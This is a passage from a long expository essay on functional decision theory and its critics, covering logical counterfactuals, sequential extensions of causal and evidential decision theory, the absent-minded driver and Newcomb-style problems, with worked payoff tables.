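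In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that added "my function outputs 'two-box'" to everything it knew could therefore prove both that box B is full and that it is empty. It has to choose which facts to give up. MacAskill doubts that it could make this choice sensibly by imagining the nearest world in which a sum has a different answer. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, that world might have no atoms or electrons, and so no boxes of money.

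CDT needs counterfactuals too, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's rest on weaker foundations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. A researcher can test a drug by giving it to only some patients, but no experiment can make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 to show what calculators would then display. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore take the graph of dependencies as given, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Soares and Levinstein add that a full version of FDT needs an account of algorithmic similarity, to settle how alike two programs must be before an agent should treat their outputs as linked.

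### Predictors that never model the agent

MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT two-boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because most ways of predicting a choice don't involve modelling how the agent makes it. The predictor might know only where the agent comes from and that Scots tend to one-box while the English tend to two-box, or she might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. Such methods are easy to find, because she needs to be only slightly better than chance to create a Newcomb problem. Her prediction is then merely correlated with the choice, like the lesion in the smoking problem, and FDT ignores it.

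The transparent Newcomb problem shows how much the method matters. Suppose that one predictor simulates the agent with 99% accuracy. Another checks for a gene that half the population carries, and fills box B for carriers because they usually one-box at a full box. A third tosses a weighted coin, simulating the agent 10% of the time and checking for the gene otherwise. An agent that would two-box on seeing an empty box then has these prospects:

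| Predictor | Chance of a full box: would one-box / would two-box | Average if it would one-box at a full box | Average if it would two-box | FDT's verdict at a full box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the agent | 99% / 1% | $990,010 | $11,000 | One-box |
| Checks for the gene | 50% / 50% | $500,500 | $501,000 | Two-box |
| Mixes the two methods | 54.9% / 45.1% | $549,451 | $452,000 | One-box |

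The agent's decision function has no influence on its genes, so one-boxing against the gene reader only gives up money. The gene reader might still be right about 99% of the public, but she can't be that accurate about FDT agents who know her method, because they all two-box, including those who carry the gene.

For the mixed predictor, let m be the probability that she simulates the agent, and t the probability that the agent has the gene. One-boxing at a full box is better on average when

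m × $979,010 > (1 − m) × t × $1,000

If t is one half, m has to exceed only about 0.05%. Even if the agent were certain to have the gene, 0.1% would be enough. An FDT agent should therefore one-box if it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the predictor simulated it, provided her simulations are 99% accurate.

Abram Demski, a decision theorist who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested accepting that the agent should two-box when the predictor relies only on a correlate of the agent's choice. MacAskill replies that this gives up much of FDT's original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The argument that one-boxers usually end up rich indeed doesn't depend on this, but it would also imply that people should not smoke in the lesion problem, and FDT's defenders already reject it there. They can therefore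 consistently accept two-boxing in these cases, though this means that FDT differs from CDT less often than the standard examples suggest.

Some of MacAskill's cases are harder to classify. A predictor might base her forecast on the agent's past choices. If the same decision procedure produced those choices, her forecast depends on that procedure, but only through its outputs for earlier inputs. Whether an FDT agent should then one-box depends on how closely those outputs are linked to the procedure's current output, which the theory doesn't specify.

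### Small changes and sudden reversals

MacAskill also argues that a trivial physical difference can change FDT's verdict. In his example, a process S makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque box. Under FDT, they should two-box. In a second version, S affects the box through a person, who looks at S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts in the money. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders would now recommend one-boxing, since someone is making a prediction, and asks why it should matter that the causal path runs through a person.

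FDT's defenders don't have to say this. A person who only looks at S is in the same position as the gene reader, so an FDT agent can two-box in both cases. FDT's verdict depends on whether the forecast would change with the output of the agent's function, not on whether a person makes the forecast.

MacAskill's other version is harder to answer. In it, S gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a full simulation of the agent. At some point FDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, although no single step seems important enough to justify this. The mixed predictor suggests a partial reply. As m rises from zero, the advantage of two-boxing shrinks from $500 to nothing, and then one-boxing gains a growing advantage. The verdict changes where the two choices are worth the same, so an agent just on the wrong side of that point loses almost nothing. Every theory that maximizes expected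 utility has such thresholds.

This works only if dependence comes in degrees or the agent can at least assign it a probability. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a procedure of the second kind. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that probably match its own decision process, and evaluates its policies. If it thinks a match is 30% likely, it gives 30% weight to the world in which the process responds as the match implies and 70% to the world in which it doesn't. It departs from CDT only if some policy scores better. By contrast, for an agent that knew the exact step at which S began to run its decision function, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from −$500 to $979,010.

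### Which algorithm is a machine running?

A probability of a match makes sense only if there is a fact about whether two processes match, and MacAskill denies that there is. A foreign calculator might display the same digits as an ordinary one but show a minus sign only when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreign minus sign marks positive numbers, both machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The machines' inner workings don't determine which description is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm is likewise a matter of interpretation, and that FDT's advice is therefore indeterminate.

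The calculator example is by itself a weak objection to FDT. Under either description, the foreign display depends on the sum of the two numbers, so it is linked to the first display. Likewise, if a predictor's computer prints "two-box" whenever the simulated agent takes one box, and the predictor knows this, she still fills box B when the simulated agent takes one box.

MacAskill anticipates a reply like this and has a more general worry. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if its physical states map onto the algorithm's states in the right way, and any complicated system may have many such mappings. Under one of them, some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. An agent choosing between boxes would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined a different output. FDT needs a restriction on mappings to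 exclude such matches. The pragmatic proposal relies on the ordinary methods people use to judge whether two algorithms compute the same function, which may be good enough in practice but don't define the relation.

Demski concedes in his published reply that FDT is vague, and says this was partly deliberate because FDT is an umbrella term for a family of theories. He regards updateless decision theory (UDT) as the clearer example, because the policy that is best by the agent's own prior is well defined for any one-player game that can be drawn as a tree of moves and chance events. A predictor's simulation can appear in the tree as another point where the same player moves with the same information. The player must make the same move at both points, so the calculation needs no logical counterfactual.

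However, whoever draws the tree must first decide that the simulation counts as a move by the same player. The indeterminacy is then in the description of the problem rather than in the decision theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, published comments from a game theorist who thinks it belongs there. On this view, people fail to formalize problems that involve powerful predictors, but their decision theories aren't wrong. FDT helps by having them treat the choice as one between outputs of an algorithm, after which standard methods give the right answer. Demski acknowledges that the tree doesn't cover multiplayer games or uncertainty about mathematics itself.

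### Changing the program instead of its output

An agent can avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that it runs a different program. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* distinguishes two readings of "if my decision algorithm output 'two-box'". "My decision algorithm" might refer to the function the agent actually uses, which makes the supposition impossible. Or it might refer to whatever algorithm the agent would be using in the imagined situation. The supposition is then false but possible, because agents can use different algorithms in different possible worlds.

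Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the second reading is arguably enough to give FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. It also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use. The first reading matters only for an agent who is certain that its algorithm would be the same even if the output were different. A person might become certain of this after years of therapy or invasive brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code might be certain from the start, and FDT's designers had such agents in mind.

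The easier reading may undermine some of FDT's other verdicts. For example, FDT recommends cooperation in the case of the two students who independently build agents with the same algorithm. But if one agent imagines having had a different algorithm, it has no reason to imagine that the other student would also have written a different one, so cooperation loses its justification.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* applies a similar idea to the transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. An agent who sees the million must be a one-boxer, so only one choice is consistent with what it knows. To give the agent a real decision, the paper erases the information about what it will choose, which also means erasing the fact that the box is full. Two consistent worlds remain. In one, the agent sees the million and takes only that; in the other, it sees an empty box and takes $1,000, so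 one-boxing does better. But this comparison matters only if the agent should care how it would have done had it seen something else, and people who think it should take both boxes when it sees a full box reject that assumption.

In a 2020 post, Taylor favours a third version, in which the agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken action Y, it would have found that its code was B rather than A. This avoids a contradiction, but the robot has to imagine that its programmers wrote different code, and perhaps that earlier events were different too.

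A reader objected that such worlds may be a poor guide to action. Suppose an agent has often chosen between a left path that always pays $10 and a right path that pays $5. Only a strange agent would go right despite this history, and strange agents might mostly exist in worlds where going right pays $100. The real agent would then go right because of a $100 payoff it cannot get. Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger, imagining a perfect maximizer choosing the worse path, but accepted that the problem resembles the smoking lesion. The objection still stands, because a world can be consistent yet irrelevant to the decision.

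### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

Kocurek believes that FDT could also cope with the impossible reading. One difficulty, which Schwarz raised, is that an agent who supposes a contradiction "A and not A" seems to have to give both A and not-A a probability of 1, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" is ambiguous here. The agent may use the word in a nonstandard way inside its supposition, while the theorist describing the agent uses it in the standard way, so the theorist's probabilities can obey the usual rules.

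This also suggests that an agent can evaluate an impossible supposition by finding another interpretation of the words on which the "if" clause is true, then checking whether the conclusion is true on it too. Kocurek mentions that artificial agents might instead learn from experience which dependence graphs give them the most utility. He doesn't claim to have a complete theory. The possible interpretations are endless, and under FDT the agent has to choose one in which the predictor's forecast changes but the laws of nature don't.

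Soares and Fallenstein discuss two earlier attempts to formalize such reasoning, one with graphical models and one with proof search. In the second, an agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get $10" and takes the action with the best proven result. But in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 proves that it will take the $5. It can then prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", so it takes the $5, which makes the original proof correct. One repair instructs the agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. This stops a consistent agent from proving its choice in advance, but only by preventing it from knowing what its own code will do.

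### Defining a logical intervention

A graphical approach has to specify what intervening on a logical fact does to things the agent has already observed. With ordinary causes the question doesn't arise, because the effects of an action lie in the future. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent has already observed that it is in the city, yet its being there depends on what its decision function outputs. An intervention can either keep that observation or forget it and recompute. It can also cut the function's output off from whatever determines it, as CDT's interventions do for actions, or leave those links in place. This gives four possible rules:

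| | Keeps observations that depend on the output | Forgets and recomputes them |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the output off from its causes | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays (closest to FDT) |
| Leaves the links in place | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays (a variant of EDT) |

Forgetting is what makes the agent pay. Cutting the links matters only when something the agent cares about is upstream of its decision.

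Applying the theory still requires a way to determine the arrows in the graph. One proposal is to infer them from patterns of probability, as researchers do with physical causes. Suppose two calculators compute 6288 + 1048. For someone who doesn't know the sum, the two displays are correlated, but once she knows it, seeing one display gives her no more information about the other. This suggests that both displays depend on the sum. But the same pattern would fit a chain in which one display determined the sum and the sum determined the other display. A larger network of facts might rule out the chain.

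This method also requires uncertainty. Once the agent knows that the answer is 7336, there are no correlations left to study, so it needs a way to return to an earlier state of ignorance. It could do this by using earlier estimates from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Another possibility, which would work even for facts the agent already knows, is to treat two facts as related if a proof of one makes the other easier to prove.

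Counting every place where the function runs creates a further problem when the agent is unsure how many such places there are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a researcher puts Beauty to sleep and tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, without remembering the first awakening. On one popular view, Beauty should think on waking that tails has a probability of two-thirds, because tails produces more awakenings. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can accept a bet that costs her $3 on heads and wins her $1 on tails. If she treats her choice as settling what she does at both awakenings, she calculates

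1/3 × (−$3) + 2/3 × $2 ≈ +$0.33

and accepts. But over many repetitions the bet loses money:

1/2 × (−$3) + 1/2 × $2 = −$0.50

Beauty has counted the second awakening twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the winnings. An EDT agent makes this mistake if it updates on being awake, and so would an FDT agent. The FDT agent can avoid the mistake by keeping the probability of tails at one half. But if, as a general rule, it doesn't update on observations but still learns from its own reasoning, it has to treat a sum worked out in its head differently from the same sum read off a calculator, which seems arbitrary.

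The forget-and-recompute rule also falls short of full policy-level reasoning about mathematical facts. If a digit of pi replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging, an agent that has calculated the digit refuses to pay. The rule doesn't make the agent forget the digit, because the digit doesn't depend on the agent's decision. The agent would pay only if it had separately committed to ignoring such knowledge.

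### The cat-belling argument

Taylor, writing as jessicata (2026), concludes in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist, and that nobody will be able to formalize the theory adequately. The title compares FDT to the plan in a fable where mice agree that a bell on the cat would keep them safe, but none of them can put it there.

The argument starts from any consistent mathematical theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that can prove what a program returns whenever the program halts. If program M returns "one-box" on input x, the theory proves that it does. Adding the assumption that M returns "two-box" on x makes the theory inconsistent, because a program can't return two different outputs on the same input. The theory then proves every statement, including every claim about what is in the boxes. jessicata thinks the question of what would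 really follow from such an assumption is not well posed. Yudkowsky and Soares in one place describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, but jessicata considers it both. jessicata is criticizing their specific formula, not UDT or versions of EDT that condition on logical facts.

The contradiction rules out simply adding the false output to everything the agent can prove. A defender of FDT could still drop or reinterpret some of those facts, as Kocurek suggests, but would have to say which ones and why. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* notes that FDT has no axiomatic formal system yet, and speculates that one might be possible if it strictly separated the agent's altered models from the real mathematics. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, by contrast, calls the whole problem "mostly settled", although its detailed theory was still unfinished. Neither gives a rule for choosing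 which facts to drop or reinterpret, which a reply to jessicata's argument would need.

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, November 2026) is a parable that offers a more practical answer, without mentioning jessicata's post. A customer sues a delivery robot for taking an hour to deliver a pizza that could have arrived in 15 minutes. The robot replies that its programming made the shorter route impossible, so any complete simulation of its space station that includes the shorter route must be inaccurate. The judge accepts a simpler simulation, which represents only the pizza's flight and lets the user choose the launch velocity. A robot that tries to plan with the complete simulation sees itself start another simulation, and so on until the memory runs out.

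Deterministic agents can therefore make useful plans by leaving their own programming out of the model. This is a good reply to the claim that determinism makes all counterfactuals meaningless. But it helps CDT more than FDT, because a pizza's flight doesn't depend on what the robot's program would have done. Newcomb's predictor has a copy of the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent has to leave a gap in its model wherever that reasoning occurs and fill every gap with the same output. It can do that only if it already knows which parts of the world contain its reasoning.

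## How do the three theories handle a sequence of decisions?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory recommend the same actions in a sequence of decisions if the agent can see what state it is in and nothing responds to its policy. In that case, an agent that chooses the best action at each step does as well as one that chooses a whole policy at the start. This can fail when someone predicts what the agent will do or when the agent forgets where it is.

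### When the agent can see the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a sequential problem in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The best policy for an MDP satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

V*(s) is the value of state s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it always acts as well as possible. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later value. If the process has a last step, the agent can work backwards from it. (If the process may go on forever, modellers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor to keep the total finite.)

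Suppose a machine earns $10 a day if the agent runs it gently and $12 if the agent runs it hard. At the end of each day, it has a 5% chance of breaking permanently if it was run gently and a 10% chance if it was run hard. The policy of always running it gently earns $10 a day for an average of 20 days, or $200, while the policy of always running it hard earns $12 a day for an average of 10 days, or $120. Comparing today's actions also favors running it gently. If the agent will run the machine gently from tomorrow on, running it gently today is worth $10 + 0.95 × $200 = $200, and running it hard today is worth $12 + 0.9 × $200 = $192.

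Running the machine hard for one day costs $8, and running it hard every day costs ten times as much, $80, because a machine run hard every day lasts ten days on average. This is an instance of the policy improvement theorem. In an MDP, the gain from changing the action at every visit to a state equals the gain from changing it once, multiplied by the expected number of visits under the new policy (with later visits discounted, if rewards are). That number is never negative, and it is at least one if we start counting from that state. Changing the action once therefore helps exactly when changing it at every visit helps.

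The theorem explains why CDT and FDT agree about MDPs. A CDT agent considers changing its action just this time. An FDT agent considers changing its action every time it is in this state, because its decision function gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Either both changes are improvements or neither is. EDT agrees too, because the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the action can't be evidence of anything else that matters.

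In an MDP, the agent also can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy, whereas in the coin game it could settle for $10 instead of $20. If no change at any single state would raise the value from that state, the policy satisfies the Bellman equation and is therefore optimal.

The argument still works when the agent can't see everything, if it remembers all its past actions and observations, because it can treat this history as its state. But the argument fails if the environment responds to the policy itself. In the transparent Newcomb problem, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000 whenever box B is full, but an agent whose policy is to take both rarely finds it full.

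### Sequential versions of EDT and CDT

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend the two older theories to environments that contain information about the agent. The agent takes an action, receives a percept (an observation that carries some utility) and repeats this until the end of a fixed lifetime. A hidden state, such as the contents of a box or an infection, can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. All the theories calculate the value of action a after history h in the same way:

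V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e) · [ u(e) + V(h, a, e) ]

Here e is the next percept, u(e) is its utility, and the last term is the value of continuing with the agent's policy. The theories differ only in the probability P(e):

| Theory | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Sequential action-evidential (SAEDT) | P(e \| h, a) |
| Sequential policy-evidential (SPEDT) | P(e \| h, a, the agent's policy for all later steps) |
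| Sequential causal (SCDT) | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

EDT has two sequential versions because an agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state. CDT has only one because an intervention is never evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the agent's future actions therefore gives the same probability for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. Under all three theories, the policy must be time consistent, meaning that its action after every history must be the best one at that point.

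The two evidential versions differ in a medical example. Half of all agents carry a parasite that will reduce their utility by 10 units. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4 units. Agents who don't see the doctor meet a kitten with probability 0.2 if they are infected and 1 if they are healthy. Petting the kitten is worth 1 unit, but infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%. Both kinds of evidential agent would refrain from petting it, as EDT agents refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

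If an SAEDT agent skips the doctor, it assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten. If it does meet one, its refusal to pet it will reduce the chance that it is infected to 1 in 21. Its total expected loss is about 4.3 units, so it pays the doctor 4. An SPEDT agent counts its refusal as evidence before any kitten appears. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32, and the expected loss to about 3.5, so it skips the doctor.

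But planning to ignore kittens doesn't change whether an agent is infected. If half the agents who follow SPEDT are infected, they lose 5 units on average, one more than the doctor's fee. An SCDT agent keeps the probability of infection at one half. It would pet the kitten and expects to lose 4.4 units without the doctor, so it pays the fee.

Everitt and colleagues also consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it two-boxes. If it signs before the prediction, the predictor will know that it will one-box. SCDT recommends signing, because the agent would then one-box and end up with $700,000. Without the contract, it would two-box and expect $501,000, assuming an even chance that the box is full. Both evidential agents refuse to sign because they would one-box anyway and expect $990,000.

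In the other version, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. The SCDT agent is indifferent to looking, and both evidential agents avoid it, for the same reasons as CDT and EDT agents in the transparent Newcomb problem.

They don't test FDT, but its verdicts follow from how it treats predictors and lesions:

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite and doctor | See doctor | Stay at home | See doctor | See doctor |
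| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one-box | Refuse, one-box | Sign, one-box | Refuse, one-box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box | Indifferent, two-box | No reason to avoid looking, one-box |

An FDT agent treats the parasite like the smoking lesion, so it sees the doctor. It refuses the contract because a predictor who models its decision function will usually fill the box even if the agent doesn't sign.

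FDT's verdict on looking depends on what the predictor forecasts. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the box's contents match the agent's actual choice. If an agent would take one box on seeing the million and both boxes on seeing it missing, either prediction would be correct, and the agent has only an even chance of finding the million. An FDT agent facing this predictor would take one box whatever it saw, and would be indifferent to looking. Under Drescher's rule, looking is worth an extra $10 on average.

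SPEDT and FDT both consider whole policies, but an SPEDT agent still conditions on what it has seen, which keeps it from reaching FDT's verdict. The agent values the policy of looking and then always one-boxing at $990,000, the same as one-boxing without looking. But once it has looked and seen a full box, it conditions on this and prefers to take both boxes, so the policy isn't time consistent and the agent can't adopt it.

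A weakness of the sequential causal theory (SCDT) is that its verdicts depend on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. A modeller can move uncertainty out of the hidden state and into chance events in the environment without changing the probability of any action or percept. The evidential verdicts stay the same, but if only one hidden state remains, SCDT gives the same verdicts as SAEDT. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for where to put the uncertainty. FDT has a similar problem, because someone has to supply a graph of what depends on the agent's decision function.

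FDT has no general formalization, which has affected which theory researchers build on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the action-evidential theory for agents that learn to predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent updates its beliefs about the world on each action it takes, so its own cooperation can be evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside because it is hard to formalize for sequences, and they note that current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions.

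### The absent-minded driver

A forgetful driver can face a conflict between planning and acting even if nobody predicts him. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a driver who must leave a motorway at the second junction to get home. Getting home is worth 4, leaving at the first junction is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The junctions look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

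His policy can only be a probability p of continuing at any junction. He leaves at the second junction with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both with probability p², so his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. If he couldn't randomize, his best option would be to continue at both junctions, for a payoff of 1.

Suppose he has made this simpler plan to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice as much as his plan, though he has learned nothing he didn't expect. But if he acts on this reasoning at every junction, he will leave at the first and get nothing. The change looks good if he makes it once but is bad if he makes it at every visit. This can't happen in an MDP.

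In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but that this produces no paradox or inconsistency. The best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, illustrates their conclusion. A driver who follows it always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. At any given junction, he should therefore think that he is at the first with probability 3/5. If he reasons causally, he holds fixed what he would do at the other junction:

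| | At the first junction (3/5) | At the second junction (2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continues now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Continuing at the first junction is worth 2 because he will then get home with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3. The options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A policy like this is ratifiable, meaning that every action it allows is best given that the agent follows the policy.

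Under CDT, continuing with probability 2/3 is the driver's only ratifiable policy. If he planned always to leave, he would know he was at the first junction. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains, CDT would then have him suppose that he continues once and leaves at the second junction, for a payoff of 4. No policy he could actually follow averages more than 4/3, so the causal calculation is a poor guide to how much he would gain by changing his policy substantially, though it does show that he shouldn't keep his present one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that every game with imperfect recall has at least one policy, or combination of policies, that is ratifiable in this sense.

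EDT can lead the driver astray because it lets his choice settle what he does at both junctions. If he also weights each possible trip by the number of junctions on it, the expected payoff he calculates is

2 × (4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

The fraction divides his average payoff by the average number of junctions he reaches, which makes short trips look better than they are. The fraction is largest when p is about 0.53, where his real average payoff is only about 1.28. This is the same double counting that led Beauty to accept a losing bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem. An EDT driver who doesn't weight trips this way chooses p = 2/3.

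An FDT driver doesn't need to work out which junction he is at. His decision function receives the same input at both, so its output sets p for both, and he maximizes 4p − 3p² directly. LessWrong's entry *Absentminded driver* points out that the two choices are linked only because of his poor memory.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates a general result by Piccione and Rubinstein. The result applies when the situation depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies of the agent, or through the same agent choosing again. If the agent weights its possible locations by how often it expects to be in them, as the driver did, every policy that is best in advance is also ratifiable under CDT.

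The converse is false, because CDT's test checks only whether a small shift in the policy would help. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which one twin believes that the other imitates her imperfectly, as though by running simulations of her. Her best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88. Her worst is to cooperate with probability of about 0.36, but this policy is also ratifiable, because a small shift in either direction makes almost no difference to her expected payoff.

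### Thirty visits to the gym

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT also helps an agent coordinate with its later selves. In their example, an agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 but would pay $1,000 to skip each of the few dozen gym visits required. They say a CDT agent will always skip, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make its later selves go. An FDT agent sees that it will face the same decision next time, so it compares always going with always skipping, and goes.

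Working backwards from the last session gives a different verdict on the CDT agent. Suppose the agent must attend all 30 scheduled sessions to get fit, which is worth $1,000,000, and that skipping a session is worth $1,000. If it has attended 29, it goes to the last one, because $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. If it has attended 28, it knows that if it goes today, it will also go to the last session and get the $1,000,000. If it skips today, it can no longer get fit, so it will skip the last session too and get only $2,000. It therefore goes today. The same reasoning applies to every earlier session. On the first day, the agent compares $1,000,000 with the $30,000 it would get from skipping every session, and it goes.

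Going today causes the agent's later self to start with one more session done, which gives that self a good causal reason to continue, so the agent doesn't have to treat today's choice as evidence about tomorrow's. If there were 40 sessions and any 30 were enough, the agent would skip ten and still get fit, for a total of $1,010,000. The problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so CDT recommends the same actions as the best policy.

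To conclude that a CDT agent would skip, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that it expects its later selves to give up even if it goes today. Let q be the probability that they would finish the course. If they would otherwise skip every remaining session, going on the first day is worth q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $29,000, and skipping is worth $30,000. The agent should therefore go if q is more than about 0.1%. To skip, it would have to be nearly certain that its later selves would give up, although each would have as much reason to go as it does.

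Such pessimism could be justified if the agent forgot its past sessions and could never find out how many it had attended. Always skipping would then be ratifiable, because a single visit would cost $1,000 and achieve nothing, but so would always going, because a single absence would waste all the other visits. CDT would recommend whichever policy the agent expected itself to follow, while FDT would still recommend going.

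Another example in the same paper fits the argument better. Ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. CDT agents who know that they all follow CDT don't vote unless they already expect the others to. They can't see one another's choices, so each has to guess what the rest will do. If they voted one at a time in full view, the last would vote after seeing the other nine vote, and by the same backward reasoning everyone before her would vote too.

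### Plans that are rational to choose but not to carry out

With a predictor, a causal decision theorist can evaluate a plan differently from the choices that make it up, even if the agent forgets nothing. The philosopher Arif Ahmed illustrates this in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) with a problem called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a highly reliable predictor expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether she was right. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The combined payoffs are:

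| Plan | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When it bets, the agent should bet that the predictor was right. Knowing this, a CDT agent that expects to one-box will one-box, and one that expects to two-box will two-box. So it follows the plan in either the first or the third row. But the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first whatever she predicted, and the second pays $50 more than the third.

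Ahmed uses this against the usual argument for two-boxing, which assumes that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that a particular alternative would have been better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports the equivalent principle for sequences of acts, which CDT violates.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Two players who defect in a prisoner's dilemma know that mutual cooperation would have been better, but neither could have brought it about alone. Similarly, an agent that is about to one-box can't also make its later self bet against the predictor. I think this is a fair defence of CDT, but it depends on a view of control that FDT's defenders reject. If the same decision function will make the later choice,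 an FDT agent takes that into account now.

Schwarz allows that plans and choices may not always agree. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* adds the option of tossing a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that the agent will toss the coin but not how it will land. An agent that had to choose a whole plan couldn't settle on one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right, because as soon as it expected to follow that plan, two-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong would look better. The only plan it could settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which averages $75.

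An agent that takes the decisions one at a time can instead one-box and then bet that the predictor was right, for $125. Schwarz favours a version of CDT that picks the best of the ratifiable options, so the agent shouldn't carry out the one plan it would be rational to choose. The extra control over its later choice costs the agent $50, because the predictor is less likely to have filled the box. A more permissive version of CDT, which allows any ratifiable option, lets the agent carry out the plan. EDT and FDT agents one-box and bet that the predictor was right, whether they choose a whole plan or one step at a time.

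A reader of Schwarz's post described a case that is harder for CDT. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill charging the agent $100 in the previous one. Let x be the agent's probability that it will keep its first box. Keeping the box has an expected value of $100x − $100 and exchanging it has an expected value of $100x − $60, so a CDT agent pays for the exchange whatever x is. It ends up with an empty box and loses $60. If it had kept its first box, that box would also have been empty, but the agent would have lost nothing.

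Schwarz answered that a CDT agent can't rationally settle on any box at the first stage and should remain undecided or choose at random. If the predictor can't foresee which box the agent will end up taking, the agent shouldn't pay to exchange it. Schwarz accepted that the agent should pay if the predictor can foresee this and the agent knows which box it has taken, but found this case worrying. EDT and FDT agents keep their first box, since the box they end up with will almost certainly be empty whether or not they exchange.

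## Which policies do learning agents settle on when others predict them?

An agent that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward can settle only on a ratifiable policy, even if another policy would bring far more. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for a broad class of learners that don't reason about predictors. These learners have no built-in decision theory, so their behavior around a predictor depends on how they learn. In the transparent Newcomb problem, such an agent learns to take both boxes whenever box B is full, and from then on it rarely finds box B full.

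### Newcomblike decision processes

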